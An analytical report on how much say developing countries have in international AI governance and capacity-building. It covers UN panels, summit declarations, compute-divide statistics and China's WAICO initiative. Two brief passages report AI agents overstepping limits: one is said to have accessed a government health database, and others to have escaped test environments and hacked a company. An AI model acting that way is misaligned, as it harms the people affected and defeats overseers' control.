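# Should the Global South Have an Equal Voice in AI Governance and Capacity-Building?

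## What an equal voice means, and who has one now

AI governance is the set of rules, standards and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. From 2019 onwards, governments did much of the early international work on it in small groups of mostly rich countries. The Global South, a political label for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, had little part in that work, though it has 88% of the world's population, according to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide*. There is no agreed list of its members. China counts itself as one, and several of the figures below change considerably depending on whether it is included.

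Developing countries ask for a say over the rules for AI. They usually also ask for capacity-building, meaning help to gain the skills, data, computing power and institutions that a country needs to use, build and regulate AI. Governments care more about capacity-building than other groups do. Before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum held in Geneva in July 2026, the organisers received over 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

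A country can gain a voice in AI governance or AI capacity without gaining the other. Every UN member can vote on AI in the General Assembly, including members with no AI chips or AI experts. A government can also accept a foreign company's data centre and training courses and still have no part in deciding how developers test the models that run there. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the first report from the UN's panel of 40 AI scientists, warns that countries that rely on foreign models and cloud services may gain access but lose practical control. Still, capacity can give a country some voice. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who mapped where cloud companies keep their AI chips, argue that states with such chips on their territory are probably better placed to impose rules on AI systems.

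### A seat, a vote and the means to use them

"Equal voice" can mean a seat where decisions are made, a vote that counts as much as everyone else's, or the expertise and money to make use of either.

A seat in the discussions is the easiest part of an equal voice to grant. In June 2026 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, met at Évian in France, and the hosts brought India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt into the discussions, but the G7's own leaders adopted the declarations. Three weeks later the Global Dialogue became the first international AI forum at which all 193 UN members sat together, according to Tanner and colleagues. Its present mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

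States have an equal vote in the General Assembly, but its resolutions on subjects like AI are non-binding recommendations. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the members of the Scientific Panel by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The other 72 member states had no recorded vote, for reasons not given in the tally. At the AI summits, governments don't vote but decide individually whether to sign the final text.

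The United Nations panel found that a shortage of technical experts keeps most countries, many rich ones among them, from evaluating the leading AI models or playing a real part in governing them. An equal vote on a safety standard is of little use to a ministry if nobody there can interpret the test results. Appointing experts from around the world helps somewhat. Eight of the panel's 40 members are listed under African states, compared with two each for the United States and China, but members serve in a personal capacity and do not represent governments.

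### The count of seven initiatives

The figure that people cite most often on exclusion comes from the UN Advisory Body, 39 experts whom the Secretary-General convened in 2023. For its final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), it took seven initiatives from outside the UN system and checked which countries were party to each:

- the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries (2019)
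- the AI principles of the G20 group of large economies (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul ministerial declaration (2024)

Seven countries were party to all of them, and 118 were party to none. Of the 68 in between, 21 had joined just one.

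| UN regional group | Member states | Party to none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |

The 7 in this count is close to meaningless because the sample includes a G7 statement, so at most seven countries could have been party to all seven texts. Those countries are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Two more countries were party to the other six texts. Without the G7 statement, the count would therefore be nine, which is hardly less exclusive but has a different cause.

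The 118 stays the same after that change, because every G7 member also belongs to the other initiatives. It is the informative number, but it has limits. The Advisory Body left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and two 2024 General Assembly resolutions, including the China-sponsored Resolution 78/311 on capacity-building. Both resolutions passed without a vote, so if joining a consensus makes a state a party, adding either one reduces the 118 to zero. The count also omits regional work and gives countries no credit for belonging to the African Union or the European Union. It therefore shows only that when governments from several regions wrote AI texts outside the UN, most of Africa, Asia and Latin America did not take part. That is still a serious finding, because some of these texts went further than the UN's.

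The clearest case is the Council of Europe's convention, the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, lists the convention's September 2024 signatories: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Norway, Moldova, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The list includes no African or Latin American state.

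The Scientific Panel's July 2026 report also misstates what the number measures. The Advisory Body counted endorsements of particular texts up to the middle of 2024, not who takes part in discussions. UNCTAD repeated the number correctly, as countries party to none of seven initiatives. The panel's report instead describes 118 countries, in the present tense, as "not engaged in major AI governance discussions", though all 193 states met in Geneva the month it appeared.

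### Four summits and their guest lists

Two of the seven initiatives came out of a series of AI summits that Britain began in November 2023 with an invitation-only meeting at Bletchley Park. The Bletchley Declaration names 28 countries and the European Union. The countries include China, India and Brazil, and the only African states are Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. At Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, none of them from Africa or Latin America. A separate ministerial text was signed by 27 countries and the EU, with the same three states again the only ones from Africa, while China attended but did not sign.

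More countries endorsed later summit statements. About 60 endorsed the Paris statement of February 2025, though the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. India aimed to put development at the centre of the New Delhi summit in February 2026, which drew delegations from more than a hundred countries and international organisations. By March, 92 countries had signed the New Delhi declaration, according to *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), published by the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries. Only 75 countries had joined any of the Advisory Body's seven initiatives, so at least 17 of the New Delhi signatories must be among the 118 that had joined none.

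Critics of the early guest lists made different complaints. *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, written by Podar, Baffour and other young advocates from the campaign network Encode ahead of the Paris summit, offered three possible reasons for a country's absence: the hosts had not invited it, it lacked the staff and resources to contribute, or the agenda did not reflect its concerns. The paper did not work out which reason applied to each country. This matters because an invitation solves only the first problem. It suggested that hosts consult the absent governments afterwards and take agenda items from them for the next summit. The South Centre objects to the number of forums as much as to the guest lists, arguing that overlapping events with competing agendas have pushed developing countries' priorities to the margins. The United Nations advisory body was milder, and thought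 selectivity understandable while governments were still experimenting but less defensible as the rules matured.

A long list of signatures is weak evidence of influence. The New Delhi declaration takes note of a series of charters and platforms, several of them expressly voluntary, and the South Centre, which admired the summit, describes the declaration's language as aspirational, so signing committed countries to little. The number of signatures also doesn't show who drafted the text, which matters more to a country that wants to shape rules.

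### Measuring the AI divide

The AI divide is the gap, between and within countries, in the ability to build, use and shape AI. The Scientific Panel breaks that ability into infrastructure, talent and the capacity to govern. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) divides it into connectivity, compute, context (local data and content) and competency. Good data exist for only some of these components.

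Compute is the processing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers need to train and run AI models. The United Nations panel reports that the United States hosts 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China 15% and the rest of the world 10%. These figures come originally from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which drew its data from company announcements, existing lists and web searches. The data stop in March 2025, sixteen months before the panel published, and the paper found that the performance of the leading machines was doubling every nine months. The dataset covers an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity. Pilz and colleagues think the overall distribution is broadly representative, though coverage varied by company and country. Researchers elsewhere can also rent time on these machines through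 the cloud, so a machine's location does not determine who uses it.

The Global South's share of that computing power depends on whether China is counted as part of it. With China, the South holds at least 15%. Without China, it shares the 10% held outside the United States and China with Europe, Japan and every other rich country. Counting China makes a similar difference for models. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 "notable" AI models, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Brookings puts the combined share of global AI compute in Africa and Latin America at 3%.

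The gap can also be measured by counting host countries. Brookings counts 32 countries with AI-specialised data centres. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, gives the same figure and says more than 150 countries have none. Deloitte, the consultancy, cites an Oxford Internet Institute count of 34 countries with public AI compute, 24 of which have enough to train models. These small differences matter less than what such counts omit. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* describes a method of this kind, based on the public websites of nine large cloud providers. It records which types of chip a country has but not how many, so a country with one modest cluster scores the same as a country with fifty. It also excludes private and government machines.

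Hosting a data centre also does not mean controlling it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*, a review of 775 data centre projects outside the United States, found that American companies operate 48% of them by investment value, which could bring those sites under American legal authority. Counts of ordinary data centres make a region look better equipped for AI than it is. Africa has 220 to 230 data centres in 38 countries, according to *The megawatt and the token* (2026), a survey by the law firm Baker McKenzie. They provide about 0.6% of the world's data centre capacity, while Africa has roughly 18% of the world's people, and many of the facilities may hold no AI chips.

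The gap in use is much smaller. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026, against 15.4% in the South. In the first half of 2025 the figures were 22.9% and 13.1%, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026). Microsoft describes the gap as widening, and it did grow from 9.8 to 12.1 percentage points, but the ratio between the two rates barely changed, from about 1.75 to about 1.8. The estimates start from Microsoft's own usage data, which the company adjusts for differences in devices and internet access, and they depend heavily on that adjustment where people mostly go online by phone. They also count anyone who used a product at least once in the period, so a student who tried a chatbot once counts the same as a programmer who works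 with one all day. Use is also only weakly related to compute. The United States has three quarters of the known supercomputing power but ranks 21st in use, while the United Arab Emirates ranks first at 70.1%.

The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) reports that middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam, supplied over 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025. That is still below their share of the world's population, which is about three quarters, and the figure leaves out the poorest states.

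There is less data on skills. A UN report on Asia and the Pacific, covered by Euronews (2025), found that one in four urban residents and fewer than one in five rural residents can do basic spreadsheet tasks. The World Bank reports that AI-related job postings grew 16% in upper-middle-income countries and 11% in lower-middle-income ones, compared with 2% in high-income countries. But a small increase produces a high growth rate when there are few postings to begin with, and postings measure employers' demand for skills rather than how many people have them. Neither source covers the officials and advisers who can evaluate a model or negotiate a standard, on whom an equal voice most depends. The nearest proxy in the United Nations panel's report is that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, but having a strategy is weak evidence of skill.

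The panel says that developers build and test models for only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages, while over 1,000 now have the digital and data foundations for inclusion. Counting languages gives one with a few thousand speakers the same weight as Hindi, so it overstates the number of people left out. It also doesn't show how poorly models may work in the languages they cover. Models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English, and safeguards may not fit local habits. The panel's example is an AI-powered scam in East Africa that runs through mobile-money platforms in local languages.

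## The case developing countries make for an equal voice

At the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements mentioned AI, whereas only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Many speakers from developing countries asked for a larger part in writing the rules. They gave three reasons, which do not all support the same kind of voice: fairness, the need for rules that work across borders, and what their countries already supply to the AI industry.

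### Fairness, effectiveness and supply

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued on grounds of fairness that AI will affect every state and so needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape" (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", or receive standards that they had little part in writing (Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026). The G77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries at the UN, has made the same demand since at least August 2025, when Iraq's delegate, speaking for the group, asked for "full inclusion of developing countries", according to the UN.

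The principle that people should have some say in decisions that affect them is hard to object to, but it doesn't settle how much say each state should have. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and India has more than 1.4 billion, so one vote per state would treat their governments equally but give each Barbadian far more say than each Indian. Mottley asks only for an opportunity to shape the rules, which is less than a veto and possibly less than a vote.

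The effectiveness argument is more practical. The United Nations advisory body argued that AI rules must be global to prevent a race to the bottom on safety and rights, and to detect and handle incidents that cross jurisdictions. On the day of the Security Council meeting, for example, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an agent built by OpenAI, an American company, had accessed a government health statistics database. A country can suffer such an incident even if it had no part in building the system.

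But the argument is stronger for some rules than for others. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, train the most capable models, so a rule about how they test those models could work with few signatories. The two governments have already made a narrow deal on AI incidents. Wide membership matters more once a model is in use, particularly an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It also matters if developers can move to countries with no rules.

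The supply argument begins with minerals. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, DR Congo's prime minister, linked AI infrastructure to her country's cobalt. Ronald Lamola, South Africa's foreign minister, linked Africa's minerals to its claim to a stake in the rules. He also called for more "beneficiation", which means processing ores at home instead of exporting them raw. The South also supplies data and labour. In 2023 *Time* magazine reported that Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour labelling disturbing text so that OpenAI could make ChatGPT safer.

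The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a submission from a civil society coalition, asks states to adopt "common but differentiated responsibilities". Under this legal principle from climate treaties, every country has duties, but countries that are richer and more responsible for the problem have heavier ones. The coalition argues for the principle because the South has borne most of the long-term cost of extraction in the digital economy.

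Supplying an input to AI is a better argument for a larger share of the income than for a seat in rule-making. The argument also helps some countries more than others. DR Congo can bargain with its cobalt, but Barbados has no comparable resource, so its case has to rest on being affected by AI.

### The argument that a seat is not enough

Scholars who study AI through the history of colonialism think that a seat at a meeting is of little use if others have already set the agenda. In *Decolonial AI* (2020), which sets out much of the theory, Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac ask whom AI norms protect and who has the power to spread them. One of their cases is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that tested its tools in Nigerian and Kenyan elections, where data protection was weak, before using them in Western campaigns. On their account, the harm lay in a relationship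 where one side experimented on the other, and inviting Kenya to a later summit on election integrity would not undo that.

Abeba Birhane's *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) argues that corporations now do through technology some of what colonial states did by political force, and that they present it as help. Her examples include Facebook's project to map Africa's population and the lending apps that spread through Kenya. In both, a company defined a social problem as one that its product could solve. She worries that imported systems fit badly with local life and crowd out local alternatives.

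In *At the Tensions of South and North* (2022), Png argues that Southern representatives can be included while the harms they came to protest continue. She wants Southern participants to challenge exclusionary processes, bring evidence of harm, and interpret rights for their own societies, including a right not to be subject to a technology at all.

Most governments make a different demand. A minister who asks for data centres and training has usually accepted more AI as the goal, while Birhane and Png leave room to refuse it. Governments can also exclude their own citizens. After the Global Dialogue in Geneva, the Global Network Initiative, a human rights and technology coalition, reported on workshops about this problem. Participants concluded that UN forums had created platforms for exchange but had not moved from "symbolic inclusion to actual agency" for affected communities.

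The decolonial argument's weakness is that it identifies the problem more precisely than the institution that would fix it. Timcke (2024) makes a more concrete criticism in *Deficits, Gaps, and Compromises in the UN's “Governing AI for Humanity”*. Timcke, a researcher at the South African think tank Research ICT Africa, faults the Advisory Body for paying too little attention to where data centres are, which laws cover them and who controls them, all of which a negotiator could try to change.

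*The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), by two scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, also plays down seats. It argues that inclusion means countries can evaluate models, regulate procurement, build datasets and get computing power. The scholars think countries lack capability, whereas Png thinks they lack the power to choose the questions. Cai and Guan's emphasis matches that of the Chinese government, which asked the UN's new Scientific Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

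### Several Souths

Cai and Guan sort the countries of the South into four types. Most African Union members put development first. ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, balances outside rules against one another. India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia try to shape rules of their own. Small island states in the Pacific and the Caribbean rely on templates from UNESCO and regional bodies. The scheme is useful, but Cai and Guan treat capability as the main cause of a country's position, which it isn't always. Barbados belongs to the last type, yet it made the strongest claim to a voice in September and offered to host the Scientific Panel's second meeting in person. Brazil and Argentina are neighbours and G20 members, but they want nearly opposite things.

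The African Union seeks to strengthen its members' weak positions by pooling them. Its Continental AI Strategy, which ministers endorsed in July 2024, treats AI as a means of development, asks members to build skills, data and infrastructure, and calls for a stronger African role in global governance. In April 2025, African governments meeting in Kigali declared that they would set up an Africa AI Fund, which they hoped would raise $60 billion from public, private and charitable sources. *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that a smaller scheme has got further. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme moved their "AI 10 Billion" initiative into implementation in October 2026, starting with five countries.

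India speaks for the South partly by bringing it together, as it did at New Delhi, but that summit produced little of substance. Apart from the declaration and its charters, AI companies made two commitments there, according to the South Centre. They agreed to advance understanding of how people use AI in practice and to strengthen tests of how models perform across languages and cultures, which bears directly on the language gap. But companies are to report their progress through existing mechanisms such as the Hiroshima framework, a voluntary scheme that began in the G7. The South's first summit therefore relied largely on a system that rich countries had designed to check its main corporate promises.

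India's interests also differ from those of the states it speaks for. It attended the Bletchley summit, unlike most developing countries, and it has the market and the engineers to build models. S. Jaishankar, its foreign minister, told the Assembly in September that each nation has a right to shape its own AI ecosystem "with the development of its own models". A country without engineers or chips can make little use of that right, though Jaishankar also promised to make AI part of India's partnerships with the South.

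Brazil has made the case through summit declarations. Under its presidency in 2024, the G20 leaders recognised a UN role in AI cooperation and called for capacity-building. In July 2025 Brazil hosted the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, Russia, India and South Africa. They issued a separate statement on AI, in which they placed the UN at the centre of global governance and asked for fair representation of the South. They also stressed national sovereignty, which suits members with very different views on rights and surveillance. The statement is good evidence that these governments agree on where the rules should come from, but much weaker evidence that they agree on what the rules should contain.

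Other governments in the South dislike the direction of the debate. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, delivering President Bola Tinubu's statement, told the Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He accepted that AI could serve war but said it could also transform health, education and farming. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate pre-emptively and to limit the liability of companies that use AI agents. An equal voice might help Nigeria change an agenda it sees as set by fear, but it holds little appeal for Milei, who objects to giving governments any control over innovation.

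G77 members did not vote together even on who should sit on the Scientific Panel. When the General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, Uruguay, speaking for the group, regretted that there was a vote at all, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Paraguay, a G77 member, voted against the list alongside the United States, and Tunisia, another member, abstained.

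### What the UN built

The Advisory Body answered the complaint about exclusion with seven recommendations in September 2024:

- a scientific panel to report on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks
- a policy dialogue among governments and other groups, twice a year
- an exchange where standards bodies could compare definitions and find gaps
- a network of centres to share training, computing power and data
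- a global fund for countries that cannot afford these things
- a framework for the data that developers use to train AI
- a small AI office inside the UN Secretariat

It considered a full international AI agency but did not propose one, reasoning that stronger powers such as verification and enforcement might become necessary only if the risks grew. Its members instead proposed a system that would inform and connect governments but not direct them.

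World leaders took up part of the plan that same month in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement attached to the UN's Pact for the Future. The Compact committed states to a panel and a dialogue. Working out the details took almost another year. The Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, which set the terms for both, by consensus on 26 August 2025. Iraq's delegate said the G77 had shown "considerable flexibility" in the talks and warned others not to mistake this for giving up its priorities.

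The Scientific Panel's only formal power is to decide what goes into its reports. The UN chose the panel's members from more than 2,600 candidates, and their term runs to February 2029. They review existing research and publish an assessment every year, with shorter briefs in between. According to Tanner and colleagues, the co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, left policy recommendations out of the first report because they thought these would politicise the evidence. This protects the panel's credibility, but a small state whose ministry has no AI specialists still has to work out alone how to respond to the risks, even though it now has a free and fairly independent account of them.

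The Global Dialogue can decide even less. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a guide for civil society groups, explains that the Dialogue produces nothing binding and that its co-chairs write up the discussion themselves. Because governments do not negotiate the text, no state can block any of it and it is quicker to produce, but it also carries less political weight.

Delegations from 163 countries, with more than 60 ministers, took part in the first session, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. All 193 UN members had a right to attend, and UN officials spoke as if all had. The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, found four areas of "emerging convergence". The UN lists them as AI's promise for development, the persistence of divides in computing power and skills, the protection of human rights and especially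 of children, and the need for cooperation. Most of this was already common ground before the Geneva session. The most useful phrase for developing countries may be the call to build "capacity, not access alone", because they can quote it in response to an offer of cheap subscriptions to a foreign chatbot.

### The fund without money

The UN has moved slowly on funding for AI capacity. The Advisory Body wanted a fund to "put a floor under the AI divide" by paying for shared computing time, datasets and testing tools. It was careful not to promise access to the most advanced computing power, which even rich countries struggle to get.

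The Compact requested "innovative voluntary financing options" from the Secretary-General but did not create this fund. António Guterres submitted a report on the options in July 2025. The UN's *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks the Compact's promises, marks the milestone as completed because the milestone was only to submit that report. In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres named a target of $3 billion. In July, he told delegates at the Dialogue's opening that he would "shortly" send the Assembly his recommendations for the fund, according to the UN's transcript, *Setting the Scene*. DR Congo's prime minister was still backing a proposed fund in September, two years after the Advisory Body suggested it.

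In Geneva, Guterres compared the $3 billion target with private investment in AI infrastructure, which approached half a trillion dollars in 2025. The target is about 0.6% of that. He also described it as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026), but this weaker comparison is true only of the few companies that take in more than $300 billion a year. Divided evenly among the 118 countries that had joined none of the Advisory Body's seven initiatives, $3 billion would come to about $25 million each. This could train many officials and rent some computing time, but it would not build a large data centre.

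The capacity network has made more progress, perhaps because it requires less from donors. By July 2026 more than 20 states had nominated centres to take part. Those states may not open their centres to foreign researchers, so the number of people the network trains will be a better measure of progress.

### Would a wider table weaken safety?

Some of the people most worried about advanced AI fear that a forum of 193 states would trade safety for development aid. The consultations before the Dialogue give this fear some support, because governments, which hold the votes, put capacity-building ahead of safety, unlike most other groups.

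The same consultations give little basis for blaming the South as a whole. More than half of the written contributions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The known split is between governments and everyone else. Without a regional breakdown, it is unclear whether Northern governments ranked the topics differently. Those who rank capacity first may also care about safety, since some capacity-building trains the people who would enforce safety rules.

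Public opinion on AI differs between richer and poorer countries, but less neatly than the debate suggests. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries by Nicole Gillespie, Steven Lockey and colleagues, found that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced ones. Yet 70% of people across the whole sample thought that AI needed regulation. The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), which covered 25 countries, found that about half of adults in Brazil were more concerned than excited about AI, much the same as in the United States, Italy and Australia. In South Korea, a rich country, the figure was 16%. Trust in today's products is also a poor guide to what people want done about future systems that might escape human control.

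The UN's record so far also counts against the objection. Its Scientific Panel draws members from every region, and in September it published a brief on the risks of misaligned AI agents, which described how OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments and hacked another company in July. The panel's broad membership did not keep the subject off the agenda. This evidence is limited because the panel's experts do not bargain on behalf of governments. The Dialogue has never had to agree on a safety rule, so it is not yet clear what 193 states would give up to reach one.

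Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his country took seriously the calls to pace development of the most advanced AI, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" by a few states or companies. He also backed the China-led initiative for global AI cooperation, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026).

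Dar has a point about how a slowdown would work. If governments froze development, the leading companies and countries would keep their lead, and a licensing system would probably favor firms that could afford the lawyers. Access to existing models for medicine or farming need not conflict with limits on training more dangerous ones. The conflict arises when access means handing over the most capable models, especially as open weights, because a developer cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it.

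Governments may soon face that choice. In November 2026 Guterres called for a framework within a year to manage AI risks, starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

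## China's capacity-building diplomacy and the charge that it seeks influence

While the UN was still working out how to pay for AI capacity, China spent nearly three years developing its own plans and forums, and in July 2026 it added an international organisation. Chinese officials present this as help that developing countries asked for. Critics see a campaign to win those countries over to Beijing's view of how states should control technology. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a government can gain influence by giving useful help.

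### From an initiative to an organisation

President Xi Jinping put forward the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. Its principles include respect for national sovereignty when countries deploy AI and the development of AI as a global public good under the UN, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted China's Resolution 78/311 on capacity-building. China followed it with an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, and in December 2024 China and Zambia founded the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, an informal UN group. The group has eighty members, including both countries and UN bodies, according to Basu (2026) in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for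 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. Its thirteen points cover safety, data standards, sustainable development and infrastructure such as computing power. The plan calls the UN the "main channel" for AI governance. Li also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and 29 states signed its founding agreement a year later.

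China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, made the case for this work to the Group of Friends in May 2025. He said in *Opening Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (2025) that all countries should discuss AI governance, promote it and share the benefits. He promised to protect developing countries' right to develop and use AI "on an equal footing". Xi later called WAICO a response to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

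This case has two strengths. China puts capacity first, as governments did in the consultations before the Global Dialogue, and it took its main text to the General Assembly, where every state has a vote, before it built anything outside the UN. But Fu described equality between countries. He said benefits should reach everyone, and said nothing about what citizens may demand of a government that uses AI on them.

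### What Resolution 78/311 asks for

The UN General Assembly's resolution *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) is five pages long, is not binding, and covers only civilian AI. In its fifteen numbered paragraphs, the Assembly uses "resolves" only once, in resolving to bridge the AI divide and increase cooperation. Otherwise it mostly encourages action or calls for it. Its most concrete instruction is for the Secretary-General to report, "within existing resources", on the challenges that developing countries face. The Assembly asks for more financing but does not specify an amount or create a fund.

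The text encourages developed countries, and developing countries "in a position to do so", to share technology "on mutually agreed terms". The owner of a technology can therefore set a price or refuse. The text gives a ministry no claim to a foreign company's chip designs or model weights. The preamble says that states should enjoy equal opportunities in AI, but the same sentence says they should respect intellectual property.

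Paragraph 6 calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". It does not mention export controls. Readers could easily take it as a complaint about American controls on chip exports, but an American diplomat could just as well cite it to demand fair treatment for foreign AI companies in China. That ambiguity probably made the paragraph easier to accept.

The resolution's human rights language is stronger than critics of China might expect. The preamble recalls the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, paragraph 2 asks states to develop and use AI with full respect for human rights, and paragraph 3 says that human rights and fundamental freedoms "must be respected". The word "sovereignty" does not appear in the text, although Basu describes the resolution as connecting AI with national sovereignty. The closest it comes is a recurring reference to countries'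 "needs, policies and priorities". A government could cite that phrase to deflect outside criticism of its surveillance, but it would still have to explain how the surveillance is consistent with paragraph 3.

Fu said that China tabled the resolution "together with the core group" of supporters. The adopted text does not name the sponsors or show who asked for which words, but it looks like a compromise. It reaffirms the resolution that the United States led three months earlier and repeats a phrase from that resolution's title, "safe, secure and trustworthy". The United States let the new resolution pass without a vote. Governments gave up little by agreeing, because the text did not oblige them to pay for anything or hand anything over.

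### Who signed the WAICO agreement

WAICO goes further than the resolution because it is based on a treaty. SESEC lists 37 signatories. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight of them signed on 30 and 31 July, two weeks after the ceremony.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
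| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

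Accounts that give different numbers of African signatories can both be correct, because some states signed later than others. Ten signed at the ceremony, the number also given in AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), and three more signed at the end of the month. By 9 November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members without naming the latest one, according to Chinese business news outlet Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

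SESEC reports a Chinese estimate that the 37 states contain nearly half of the world's people and territory. China's own 1.4 billion people make up a large share of that population. The list does not include India, Nigeria, DR Congo or Barbados, which all spoke about AI at the UN in September, and it includes only 13 of Africa's 54 states.

The organisation also does not fully exist yet. Its 38 "founding members" have signed an agreement that needs three ratifications to enter into force. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and the foreign ministry said China was the first to do so. No second ratification appears to have followed by early December.

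### How WAICO would make decisions

Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, has gone through the agreement article by article. A Council of all the members takes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can meet only if two-thirds of the members attend. It tries to reach consensus, and if every effort fails, a proposal needs two-thirds of the members "present and voting". The numbers depend on how many states ratify:

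| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum votes | Votes needed if every member votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras says 13 votes could carry a decision among 29 members, but 13 out of 20 is 65%, just under two-thirds. He also warns that one vote in favour could be enough in an organisation of three, but this could happen only if the other state at the meeting abstained and the rules treated it as not voting. His underlying worry is sound, because a three-member WAICO would be close to a private arrangement between China and two partners.

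If most signatories ratify, the formal rules benefit small states. China has no veto under the voting rules Magliveras describes. If all 38 members voted, the 13 African signatories on SESEC's list could block any decision by voting against it together, since a proposal would need 26 votes and only 25 would remain. No African government had comparable power over the G7's statements on AI or the texts of the early summits.

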